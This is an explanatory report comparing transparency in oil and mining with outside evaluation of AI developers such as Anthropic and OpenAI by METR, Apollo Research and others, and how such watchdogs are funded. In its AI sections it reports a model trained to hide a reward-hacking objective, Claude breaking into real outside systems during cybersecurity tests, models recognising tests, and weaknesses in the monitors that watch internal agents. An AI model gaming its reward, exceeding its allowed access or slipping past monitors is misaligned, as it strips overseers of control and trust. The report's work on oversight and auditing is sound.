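Campaigners asked for figures on each project instead. The European and Canadian disclosure laws require them, and the EITI made them compulsory for financial years ending on or after 31 December 2018. Readers can use these figures to check whether a company paid what it owed. If a mine sold $200 million of ore under a contract that set a 5% royalty, it owed about $10 million, and a payment of $6 million would need explaining. But readers need the contract to know the royalty rate, and many governments kept contracts secret. The EITI has required countries to publish new contracts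 since January 2021, but only encourages them to publish older ones.

The EITI also requires companies that hold or apply for licences to name the people who ultimately own them, because a minister might award a licence to a company that he secretly controls. Ownership registers depend on people telling the truth. When Global Witness analysed Britain's general register of company owners in 2018, it found more than 4,000 listed owners under the age of two. Watchdogs can also lose access to registers. In November 2022 the European Union's highest court struck down a rule that had opened ownership registers to everyone, and several countries closed theirs.

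Global Witness sometimes went undercover to learn things that no register would contain. For an investigation released in 2016, a man working for the group visited thirteen New York law firms, posing as an adviser to an African official who had made a suspicious fortune from mining rights and wanted to spend it in the United States. Lawyers at all but one suggested ways to move the money without revealing whose it was. These were preliminary meetings and nobody took the official on as a client, so the recordings showed how easily such an official could get this advice, but not that any of the lawyers had laundered money.

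### The OPL 245 oil licence

OPL 245 is a large oil block off the coast of Nigeria. In 1998 the country's oil minister, Dan Etete, awarded it to Malabu, a company in which he held a stake under a false name. Years of disputes followed, during which Shell also acquired a claim to the block. In 2011 Shell and the Italian company Eni paid the Nigerian government about $1.3 billion for the block, and the government then passed on about $1.1 billion for Malabu.

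Reconciliation would have found nothing wrong, since the companies' and the government's figures would have matched. Project-level figures would have shown a large payment for OPL 245, but not where the money went next. A register of owners might have helped if Etete had given his real name.

The details came out because middlemen who had worked on the deal sued Malabu for their fees. One case reached the High Court in London, where the evidence included testimony and documents about the negotiations. In 2013 the judge found that Etete had held a stake in Malabu from the beginning. Global Witness followed the litigation and joined other campaigners in taking a complaint to prosecutors in Milan.

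In 2017 Global Witness and Finance Uncovered, a group of investigative journalists, published leaked Shell emails, including one with the remark that Etete could "smell the money". Shell had long said that it paid only the government. After the leak it acknowledged dealing with Etete and said this was the only way to settle the dispute over the block.

Milan prosecutors put Shell, Eni and thirteen people on trial, arguing that much of the money had been spent on bribes. Both companies denied wrongdoing. In March 2021 the court acquitted every defendant, finding that the prosecution had not proved its case. The acquittals became final in 2022, when the state dropped its appeal.

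By then campaigners had identified the man behind Malabu and established how the money reached the company and what Shell's staff had known about him. This was far more than any transparency scheme would have shown them, but it still didn't prove a crime. An AI watchdog that obtained a developer's internal messages could face the same problem. An engineer's worried email might show that the company knew about a danger, but a court would also need to know what the company then did and whether any law forbade it.

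### What anyone can see of an AI developer

Public documents are the easiest evidence to get, and others can check a watchdog's reading of them. They show what a developer has promised and how it defends its decisions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, breaks its argument about misalignment into eight claims and lists ways the argument could be wrong, including that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Readers can look for weak steps in the argument but can't examine most of the data behind it.

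The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 indicators, on topics such as training data, computing power, risk testing and how people use the model. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. In the December 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and their models' effects on users.

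By 2025, the index had changed many of its indicators and added new companies, so the fall in the average doesn't prove that each developer became more secretive. The index also measures disclosure, not safety, so a company could earn a good score for publishing alarming test results.

Companies sometimes disclose problems that no outsider could have found. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's August risk report revealed that the filters had not covered these contractor chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Someone testing the public version of Claude during that time would probably have found the filters working normally.

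Anyone with an account can test a released model, and this works well when the harm is visible in the model's output. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images made by xAI's Grok and estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. The group didn't need xAI's permission or any knowledge of how Grok worked.

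Questioning a model works less well for rare or hidden behaviour, because a tester may never think of the prompt that would trigger it. Developers can also hinder testing. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) warned that researchers who probed models for dangerous behaviour risked losing their accounts, and asked companies to promise not to punish good-faith research.

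### Why questions and answers are too little

Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the technical case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). A tester with "black-box" access can see only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access, which Apollo Research wants, also lets the tester see the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) and the calculations it performs to produce an answer.

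White-box access makes the search for failures much more efficient. The tester can calculate how small changes to a prompt would alter the model's answer, and keep making the changes that bring it closer to misbehaving. With black-box access, the tester mostly has to guess. White-box access also lets the tester retrain the model. If a small amount of training brings back a dangerous skill, the developer had suppressed the skill without removing it.

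The paper also argues for access to "outside-the-box" information, such as training data, documentation and the results of the company's own tests. These can show why a model behaves as it does, which its answers alone may not.

Anthropic researchers later tested some of this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated system that scored its answers. For example, it added chocolate to recipes that did not need it because it had learned that the system gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

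There were only four teams, and the fourth might have just been less lucky. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so the experiment does not show how much each mattered. Still, it is a rare case in which the researchers knew the right answer in advance and could check which teams found it.

Some developers, such as China's DeepSeek, publish their models' weights, so any researcher with enough computing power can do white-box work on those models without asking permission. That makes them easier to study in this way than Claude or ChatGPT, though outsiders still don't get the training records.

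### What a developer can show an evaluator

Testing before release gives a developer time to fix problems before they affect the public, but its usefulness depends on how long testers have. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, when they had previously had months.

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it could also read some of the model's written reasoning and OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" about how it had trained the model. The checklist helped METR interpret its tests, but METR had to trust OpenAI's answers. Lucas Sato of METR said the published version left out further details of the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. He said the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable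 for a document "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact".

For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test models they were using internally, read those models' reasoning and review private evidence about whether AI agents could harm the company running them. METR wrote a confidential report for each company. The companies then chose which private evidence could appear in the public report, but they had no editorial control over the report itself.

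Evaluators with access to training records can learn things that no test of a finished model would show. For example, they can look for moments when training rewarded a model for cheating, or check how often the company's monitors raised an alarm and how staff responded.

Preparing those records for an outsider can also reveal incidents the developer missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had given it access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while assembling material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then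 widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Anthropic's own staff, rather than METR, found the fourth incident, and they found it because METR was going to read the files. This is an unexpected benefit of inside access, and a company could get some of it by preparing its records as if an outsider were about to read them.

Companies tend to open up their staff and internal messages last. An evaluator who has only documents can answer only the questions they already know to ask. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". Employees' messages to each other can show what worried them at the time, before anyone had a reason to prepare an explanation. But employees can be wrong about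 their own company, as METR found at Anthropic.

### METR's work at Anthropic

METR's first review of Anthropic's research on automation in 2026 showed what an evaluator with access to private material could add. In February, Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including a staff survey. Only 16 people took part in the survey. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk in any case.

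Inside access let METR see that Anthropic's argument was weak, and METR said it would probably have rejected the company's conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It accepted the conclusion because of outside evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

Later in the year METR worked at Anthropic on three different sets of terms:

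| Work | What METR could see | What Anthropic could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Review published on 20 October | The internal version of the August risk report | Any part of the review, or all of it |
| Assessment published on 5 November | Internal data, the private risk report and about fifteen interviews | Any non-public information |
| Access announced on 15 October | Offices and internal tools, for six METR staff | Certain sensitive information, with no veto over the report |

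#### The October review

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes. The reviewers described their work as "relatively lightweight" because they read only the internal report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it asked for no redactions, and METR made only small changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

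Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But they thought the risk was low mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do great harm, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in risk.

Some of the reviewers' doubts came from examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. After reading these examples, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

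#### The November assessment

In its larger project, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The project ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic, though the company gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. METR studied Anthropic's computing power, staff numbers, internal use of AI and scores for unreleased models, but did not ask to try those models itself. Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

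Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies to tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers. AP (2026) reported more simply that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

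The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025 and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one. The margin of error was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

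When METR included models from other developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' ability, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but was very unsure of that number. In interviews, one researcher said colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now they tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

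In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff also reported that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An employee may write code 12 times faster and still wait days for a training run to finish, so the company's progress may have sped up far less than its employees feel it has. An evaluator who relied only on interviews could have greatly overestimated the speedup.

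*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. METR also reported that AI could not yet on its own make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though staff described "signs of life".

#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material included important intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say where Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. It still had trouble describing some redactions without revealing their contents.

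METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic did not change METR's main conclusions, but few people outside the two organisations could check whether the evidence supported those conclusions.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check midway through the project. METR was going to examine how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but had not reached a conclusion when the check ended. Outsiders would like to know this split, especially if developers promise to slow capabilities work while safety research catches up.

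The arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October should give METR more control over what it publishes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like" access for the METR team. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that the company cannot veto the team's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says it kept the power to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

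The November report does not show how those narrower redaction rights work in practice, because METR began that project two months before the announcement and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The narrower rights will first be tested when a report contains something that Anthropic would rather hide but that falls outside the agreed categories.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, two months after Sam Altman pledged employee-level access, OpenAI signed agreements giving four organisations access to particular parts of its work.

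Apollo Research has a team of six for its four-month pilot. Mowshowitz quotes the claims that the team will examine:

1. Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversive behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

For the first stage, OpenAI will supply selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and records from its monitoring systems. Apollo plans to publish two reports and to state in them what it could not assess.

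METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Within the agreed limits, METR can set its own priorities and search for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another test of the systems that monitor OpenAI's internal agents. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research had already found vulnerabilities in a similar three-week exercise. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified this.

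Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks the work looks a lot like ordinary contracting. The fourth organisation is Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems.

#### Talking to staff

Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

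Suppose an engineer mentions that somebody switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found. Without access to those records, it would have to ask OpenAI for a formal statement, known as an attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions, but readers might never learn what the engineer had said.

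This rule has a reasonable purpose, since a casual remark can be mistaken and a company may want to correct it. But it also gives OpenAI advance notice of what its staff have told the assessors, and employees who know this might well keep quiet.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to delay publication and can redact confidential information, including evidence behind a finding. It cannot redact something just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects readers' ability to judge its conclusions. These terms are better than a general right to edit, but the most damaging evidence in an AI company may also be confidential for an ordinary reason, such as that it reveals how a model was trained.

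#### The gap between the pledge and the agreements

Von Arx told NPR that the assessors had access only to narrow areas, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's Slack. She asked people to imagine being an employee who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. Mowshowitz reports that some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

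OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to other employees and seek official statements about things they had heard informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said OpenAI was giving them deep access to sensitive models and tools that its own researchers use.

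Both descriptions are fair. Outside evaluators used to lack checkpoints and training records from a developer's largest run, and METR may learn a great deal from them. But Altman promised more than access to selected records. Unlike an OpenAI employee, the four assessors cannot ask someone they don't know at the company why a safety test is late, or read the messages in which people argued about it, so the agreements do not keep his promise on this point.

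### The arguments over secrecy

Anthropic says it keeps some evidence private because it could help malicious people, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power or training. It wants evaluators to see this evidence on the public's behalf. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions in the November report made METR's work harder to check, but defended them with the company's usual argument that disclosure could help other developers go faster.

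Letting evaluators take material away also creates a security risk. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense, and in May, others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believed the attackers obtained nothing sensitive but described both incidents as near-misses. A developer might reasonably cite them when deciding how much material to give a small nonprofit.

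Having evaluators work on the company's own equipment removes some of that risk. Casper, Ezell and colleagues had already suggested physical, technical and legal protections of this kind. These protections give companies less reason to cite secrecy when refusing to show evaluators evidence, but they don't settle what evaluators should be able to publish.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes the strongest argument for publishing more. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks the science of controlling AI is too immature for evaluators to issue verdicts. Companies have not made claims precise enough to verify, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure the risk. Cotra therefore thinks people should be able to examine the evidence and reach their own view.

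Cotra expects this to let developers copy each other's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from rapid progress, could join the discussion. The public could also judge the evaluators, since one that was incompetent or too friendly with developers would have to show its work.

Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR's report on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, for example, described its methods but left out the prompts it had used. Cotra still thought a careful reader could interpret the evidence in that report about as well as its authors. Six weeks after Cotra published the essay, METR released its November assessment of Anthropic, which readers could not interpret as well as METR could.

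The dispute is partly about what Anthropic removed. A training method could obviously help a competitor, and leaving it out may do little harm to a reader who only wants to know how fast the company is moving. Estimates and forecasts might also help a competitor decide where to invest, but they are close to what METR was trying to tell the public. Outsiders can't judge whether the redactions were justified without seeing the redacted evidence. METR has seen it, and reported Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing that reason.

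### What a reader can still check

Readers of the November report can use public benchmark scores for Anthropic's released models to calculate whether the models have improved faster since October 2025. Their result will be rougher than METR's, because METR also had scores for unreleased models and knew when each model became available to most employees. The public knows only the release date, which can come much later.

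METR published the range from 1.1 to 2.9 and the lower figure for all developers together, so readers can also see how far its conclusion depends on its choices. They can use the same numbers to argue that "about twice as fast" is too confident. METR's table of redactions shows which conclusions deserve extra caution. A year from now, readers will be able to compare new models with METR's view that nothing obvious would stop further acceleration.

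Watchdogs cannot check the estimate that AI caused 80% of the speed-up, or look at the examples that made METR doubt Anthropic's monitoring in October. They have to decide whether to trust METR on those questions, and a second evaluator with the same access would help them more than another long report from METR. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

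### Comparing inside and outside teams

The evidence so far suggests that watchdogs with inside access find real problems. METR noticed a miscounted survey answer, saw examples that cast doubt on Anthropic's monitoring, and found vulnerabilities at OpenAI. In its other review of the August risk report, METR thought, based on private evidence, that Anthropic might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

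But in each of its reviews, METR still agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low. So far, inside access has mostly changed how much confidence people should have in the company's reasoning, and less often the final verdict. The verdicts may have been right, or METR may have missed something, and readers can't tell which from its reports.

A fair test of how much watchdogs miss without inside access would give two equally skilled teams the same model and amount of time. One team would work inside the company, while the other would have only public documents and the ability to question the model. Each would submit its findings to a third party before seeing the other's. If the outside team found nearly everything the inside team did, developers could avoid much of the work of giving watchdogs inside access. Researchers would also have to check which findings were true, since a team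 with more records may just raise more false alarms.

The company could make the test more informative by planting problems, as Marks and colleagues did with their chocolate-loving model. Without telling either team, it might hide a gap in the monitoring records or train one checkpoint to cheat in a particular situation. If the inside team reports nothing, the company may be safe or the team may have missed a dangerous fault, and the company can tell which only by planting a fault.

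## Who pays the watchdogs

Inside access takes a lot of staff time, and METR needed somebody other than Anthropic to pay for its assessment of the company. In oil, gas and mining, a few Western governments and foundations have provided most of the funding for scrutiny. In AI, most of it comes from a few people who made fortunes in technology, some of whom have invested in the companies under scrutiny.

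### The budgets behind oil and mining scrutiny

The EITI's international secretariat runs validation and supports 55 member countries. EITI's progress report for 2025 puts its income at $11.4 million:

| Source | Income in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and other donors, core funding | $5.2m | 46% |
| Governments, foundations and other donors, for specific projects | $3.4m | 30% |
| Mining companies | $1.2m | 10% |
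| Oil and gas companies | $1.1m | 10% |
| Commodity traders and financial institutions | $0.2m | 2% |
| Member countries | $0.3m | 2% |

The companies' combined 22% came from many firms, so no single firm could seriously damage the secretariat by leaving. But the industry's true share is somewhat higher, because the project money includes a grant from the BHP Foundation, the mining company BHP's charity. That grant paid for work on exposing the hidden owners of extractive companies, which poses little threat to BHP because BHP is a listed company.

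Donors who pay for projects also help decide what the EITI looks at. Switzerland, home to many of the world's commodity traders, paid for work on commodity trading, and Belgium paid for studies of mining in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Both subjects deserve attention, but the secretariat might have had to drop them without an interested donor.

The national committees have separate budgets. Voconiq and Square Circle judged that state budgets were their most sustainable source of funding, with donors sometimes filling the gaps. But the combined funding was often too small for the committees' work plans and could "ebb and flow" from year to year. In a 2025 review, 66% of the people consulted said the committees lacked the resources to deal with substantive issues.

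Campaigners depend on fewer donors than the secretariat does. Publish What You Pay, which renamed itself the Resource Justice Network in July 2025, has more than 1,000 member organisations in over 50 countries, but its own income that year was only £2.4 million. The network's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists eleven donors, none of them an extractive company. The Ford Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation and Finland's foreign ministry gave about 70% of the money. The African Climate Foundation, the only donor based outside Europe and North America, gave about 2%.

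The network recognises the risk of relying on a few large donors. Because it passes some of its money on to members, a small group in Africa or Asia could lose a grant if an American foundation stopped funding the network. The donors also overlap. The Ford Foundation funds both EITI projects and the network, and Norwegian aid reached the network through Global Witness.

About three quarters of the network's income was unrestricted. Climate and energy funders gave nearly half of the rest, in the same year that the network made the shift away from fossil fuels one of its three main goals. Its members had endorsed that strategy at an assembly in Jakarta, so the funders may have followed the campaigners, but the accounts don't show who influenced whom.

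#### What the aid cuts did

In 2025 the United States dismantled USAID, its foreign aid agency, and the EITI lost USAID's support. Several other donors were slow to renew their agreements. But the secretariat's income rose from $10.6 million to $11.4 million because other governments gave more core funding. The secretariat also spent less than planned and ended the year with a surplus of nearly $1 million.

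The secretariat kept a reserve partly because some major funding was uncertain. The reserve was $2.3 million at the end of 2023 (EITI, 2024) and $3.1 million two years later. Most governments' contributions are also small enough to replace. Britain, for example, promised £300,000 in FCDO's *Memorandum of Understanding — Amendment Letter 5* (2025).

Local groups had less protection. In April 2025 the EITI surveyed 123 civil society organisations and partners in its member countries. While 56% reported no direct financial disruption, 27% said the funding changes had affected their budgets, and about one in ten was under significant strain. These figures probably understate the damage, because the survey came only about three months after the American aid freeze began and groups that had already closed could not answer it.

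The Resource Justice Network spent about £450,000 more than it received in 2025, although USAID was not among its donors. It covered the difference with grants from earlier years. Groups that lost American aid have probably turned to the same foundations that support the network. The effect of that competition will be clearer once charities publish their 2026 accounts.

### The size of AI watchdogs

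In November 2025 Coefficient Giving granted $36.6 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers later spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face incident. The grant is large for a nonprofit, but Anthropic took in the same amount about every seven hours during the first nine months of 2026.

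The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that Coefficient gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, roughly 70% of the money from all the funders listed. Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises rich donors, came next with $60 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $35 million, most of it for work on AI. These estimates count some money twice because funders also give to each other. A large part of the total pays for technical research and training, which leaves much less for monitoring companies.

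Individual organisations can be even more dependent. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, lists its larger donations in *Funders*. Coefficient has given it $47.8 million since 2022, about 96% of the value of the donations listed with an amount. If Coefficient stopped giving, Epoch would struggle to replace the money.

Groups outside the AI safety world rarely receive grants of this size. ICAAD, a human rights nonprofit, complains that society asks the groups with the smallest budgets "to watch systems built with trillions".

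### Coefficient Giving's ties to Anthropic

Coefficient's main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Gyges argues that Coefficient's money compromises the field because the couple are investors in Anthropic. Anthropic named Moskovitz as a participant when it announced its first funding round in May 2021.

The same announcement named three other investors with ties to AI safety funding. Jaan Tallinn funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Eric Schmidt funds Schmidt Sciences with his wife, Wendy. The Center for Emerging Risk Research now gives grants as Macroscopic Ventures. So the backers of four of the largest AI safety funders, including Coefficient, invested in Anthropic at the start, though they may have sold or given away their shares since then.

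Coefficient also has a family tie to Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported that Holden Karnofsky, the husband of Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, had joined the company. Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, with Moskovitz and Tuna. He later led the rewrite that removed the commitment to pause from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

Coefficient denies serving Anthropic. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He also said Coefficient had less of a personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Coefficient told Transformer, in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, that it increasingly worked with other donors, though the $300 million it cited was for global health.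 It has also admitted that it holds "a concentrated share" of AI safety funding and urged others to give.

Coefficient Giving requires staff who investigate grants to declare close relationships that could create a conflict of interest. An earlier version of the policy, from Open Philanthropy, lists relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors. These rules are sensible for staff, but Gyges is worried about the donors.

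The evidence that these ties have affected grants is thin. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has publicly said that Coefficient refuses to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A funder could have many other reasons to turn down a protest group, including doubts about its tactics. Redwood's investigation isn't evidence either way, because it concerned OpenAI, and nobody would expect investors in Anthropic to object to that. Transformer, which reported Elmore's accusation, gets most of its money from Coefficient and disclosed this in the same article.

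Watchdogs' financial ties to AI developers may grow, because all seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the November share offering made that wealth much easier to spend. Under Anthropic's new policy, outside reviewers should have no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky has pointed out that its employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

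TNW raises the separate concern that the budget for scrutinising AI now depends on the value of AI shares. If share prices collapsed, donors would have less to give just as companies short of money had more reason to cut their safety work.

### METR's policy on money and free model use

METR says it is funded by donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also does not take donations from employees of frontier developers. This rule has become stricter. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR would consider gifts from such employees if the employees were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half its funding.

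METR does accept "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Barnes cited this as one reason METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR has not put a price on the tokens, so outsiders can't tell how much more it would have to raise without them.

METR could pay for its everyday use of public models, but that would take money it also needs for salaries. Barnes says fundraising already limits its hiring because AI companies pay so well. Unreleased models are not for sale, so a company that wanted to hurt METR could do more damage by refusing access than by charging for tokens.

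METR's list of supporters only partly bears out Gyges's argument. Coefficient isn't on it, although METR says it has many donors who aren't listed. The list includes Schmidt Sciences and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both with money from early investors in Anthropic. It also includes sources with no obvious interest in the company, such as The Pew Charitable Trusts and Britain's AI Security Institute. METR says its reports disclose any relevant conflict of interest that it can't remove.

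### Gifts from the companies' side

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it. Its first big round of grants, in December 2025, gave $40.5 million to 208 nonprofits, mostly community groups with no role in monitoring AI. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expects the foundation to spend about $250 million on AI safety in 2026, which would make it one of the three largest funders in the field. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the team responsible for that work, whose subjects include biosecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people.

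A watchdog that accepted one of these grants would be taking money from an organisation whose wealth depends on OpenAI's success and most of whose directors sit on OpenAI's board. The watchdog might still criticise OpenAI, but its critics could fairly ask whether the funding had influenced any finding in the company's favour.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would spend $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits for a year to help those organisations use AI. The programme isn't aimed at watchdogs, but a charity with a fellow funded by Anthropic may hesitate to sign an open letter against the company.

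### The FrontierMath episode

Epoch AI takes money from AI companies as well as from donors, and in one case it did not tell people who needed to know. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems so hard that leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. In December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25%. Epoch revealed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark only after that announcement.

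A contractor who had worked with Epoch complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that mathematicians had written problems without knowing who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had "made a mistake in not being more transparent".

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch would withhold so that Epoch could test models independently. Epoch was still finishing this set when it published the explanation, so nobody could have used the set to check o3's score in December. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

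According to Fortune (2025), Besiroglu said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding sooner. Epoch itself said that it needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, but that the contract allowed it to tell the mathematicians an AI company was sponsoring their work.

Epoch promised to tell the public and future contributors from the start who was paying and who could see the data. It now lists its clients, which for 2025 and 2026 include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but doesn't disclose how much each paid. Before taking on work, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It also discloses that it invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, and argues that any gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most.

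These changes deal with the secrecy, but Epoch still works for companies whose models it measures. Even so, in April 2025 it reported that the public version of o3 scored about 10%, far below the figure OpenAI had advertised. The scores weren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI may have used more computing power and Epoch used a newer set of problems. Publishing the result still counts in Epoch's favour, because it could easily have kept quiet to please its client.

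### Five ways to pay

Watchdogs could get their money in at least five ways:

| Way of paying | Can the company stop the money? | Does it last? | Who picks the watchdog? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company fees | Yes | Until the contract ends | The company |
| Philanthropy | Not directly | Until donors lose interest or money | Donors |
| Public grants | Only by lobbying | Until the government changes its priorities | Officials |
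| Industry levy into an independent fund | No, if the law requires it | As long as the law does | The fund's trustees |
| Fees set and assigned by a regulator | No | As long as the law does | The regulator |

Apollo Research generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay the market rate. It refuses payment that depends on its findings, takes no other grants or investments from those companies, and takes staff with a financial interest off the evaluation. These rules stop a company from buying a particular result, but the company can still choose a more agreeable evaluator next time. Apollo presents the arrangement as suitable only until better ones become practical.

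Philanthropic funding removes a company's direct control over a watchdog's money but makes the watchdog depend on a handful of donors. It also doesn't give evaluators access to a company that refuses it.

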